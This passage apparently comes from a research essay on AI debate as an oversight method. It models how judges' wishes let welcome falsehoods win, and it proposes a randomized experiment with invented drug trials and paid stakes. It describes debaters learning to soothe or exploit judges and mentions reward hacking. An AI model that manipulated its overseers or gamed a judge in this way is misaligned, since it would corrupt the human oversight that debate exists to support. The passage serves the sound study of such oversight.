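When 75% of the clues are right, even an unwelcome truth wins most of the time, so a system that could choose which side to defend would do best defending the truth. When only 60% are right, a welcome falsehood beats an unwelcome truth more often than not, and the same system would do better defending the falsehood. With these thresholds, the switch happens at about 65%. This is worrying because developers want to use debate for hard questions, where a judge has trouble telling good evidence from bad.

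If developers assign the sides, a system can't choose to argue for the falsehood, but it can still learn bad ways of arguing. When it argues for the welcome verdict, it needs only a small lead, so it gains little by finding better evidence. When it argues for the unwelcome one, it gains from anything that lowers the judge's resistance. For example, it could learn to mention that kidney disease is treatable, which may comfort Ben but has no bearing on whether he has it.

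The harm is much smaller if judges want different things. If half of them hope for each answer and 60% of the clues are right, a false answer wins 35.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for an even-handed judge. So the danger is greatest when nearly all the judges want the same answer, as when a company's own staff judge whether its new product is safe. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk.

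Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which training debaters with a weaker language model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. But they cite another 2026 study as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the developers intended. A language model has no health of its own to worry about, so it should lack Ben's motive. It could still have learned from people's ratings which conclusions they prefer.

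### How could researchers test the prediction?

The experiment would need judges who start at 50% confidence, want different answers and read the same debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* already calls for research that measures judges' prior beliefs and biases and tests whether debate reduces their influence. This experiment would go further by randomly assigning which answer each judge wants, so that the preference is unrelated to the judge's prior beliefs.

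For instance, the debaters could argue over which of two invented drugs, A or B, worked better in an invented trial. The researchers prepare two case files, one in which A is better and one in which B is, and toss a coin to decide which file each judge gets. They tell the judges about the coin toss and, before the debate starts, ask them for the probability that A is better, to confirm that they begin near 50%. Both debaters can cite documents in the file.

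One group of judges will get £10 if A is the better drug, another will get £10 if B is, and a third has no stake. The money must depend on which drug is better, not on the verdict, or judges could vote for whichever answer paid them. They should also earn something for a correct verdict, but then a cautious judge who gets £10 if A is better might vote for B as insurance. The researchers can largely avoid this by paying only the stake or the accuracy reward, and tossing another coin at the end to decide which.

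Judges given the same file all read the same transcript, written in advance. The researchers tell half the judges that AI systems wrote it and half that people did. To make both descriptions true, they could have people write the arguments with help from AI, though they would then have to describe the authorship carefully. After each round, the judge gives a new probability and either asks for another round or decides.

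The researchers would then compare:

- how many more rounds judges request when the welcome or the unwelcome side is ahead
- how many cited documents they open for each side
- how reliable they think each debater is
- how often their verdict is right when the truth is welcome and when it is unwelcome

A judge's ratings of an AI would not be enough to show whether the judge demands more proof from it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a donation with an AI chatbot or another person, or not discuss it at all. People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A judge could likewise rate an AI debater as unreliable and still accept its answer.

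The number of judges depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 60% of those who hope that A is better choose A, compared with 45% of those who hope that B is. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual two-sided 5% test, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170 judges.

With three kinds of stake and two supposed sources, the experiment would need about 1,020 people. That is enough to detect a preference for the welcome verdict among judges of supposed AI debaters, but two other comparisons would need more. If 52.5% of the judges without a stake chose A, halfway between the other groups, it would take almost 700 judges per group to distinguish them reliably from either. Researchers need that comparison to find out whether judges are too hard on unwelcome answers or too easy on welcome ones. Testing whether the bias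 is 15 points larger with one source than with the other would take about 340 judges in each group with a stake.

Ten pounds may also be too weak a motive. Coutts and Barron found no special bias towards good financial news, so if the payment had no effect, the prediction could still hold for people judging their own health. A second version could borrow from the 1998 saliva study. All the judges would hear that half of all people have TAA, then read the same debate about whether their own sample contains it. As in that study, one group would hear that TAA is healthy and the other that it is harmful, so the welcome answer would be the opposite for each group. This version would again require deceiving people about their health.
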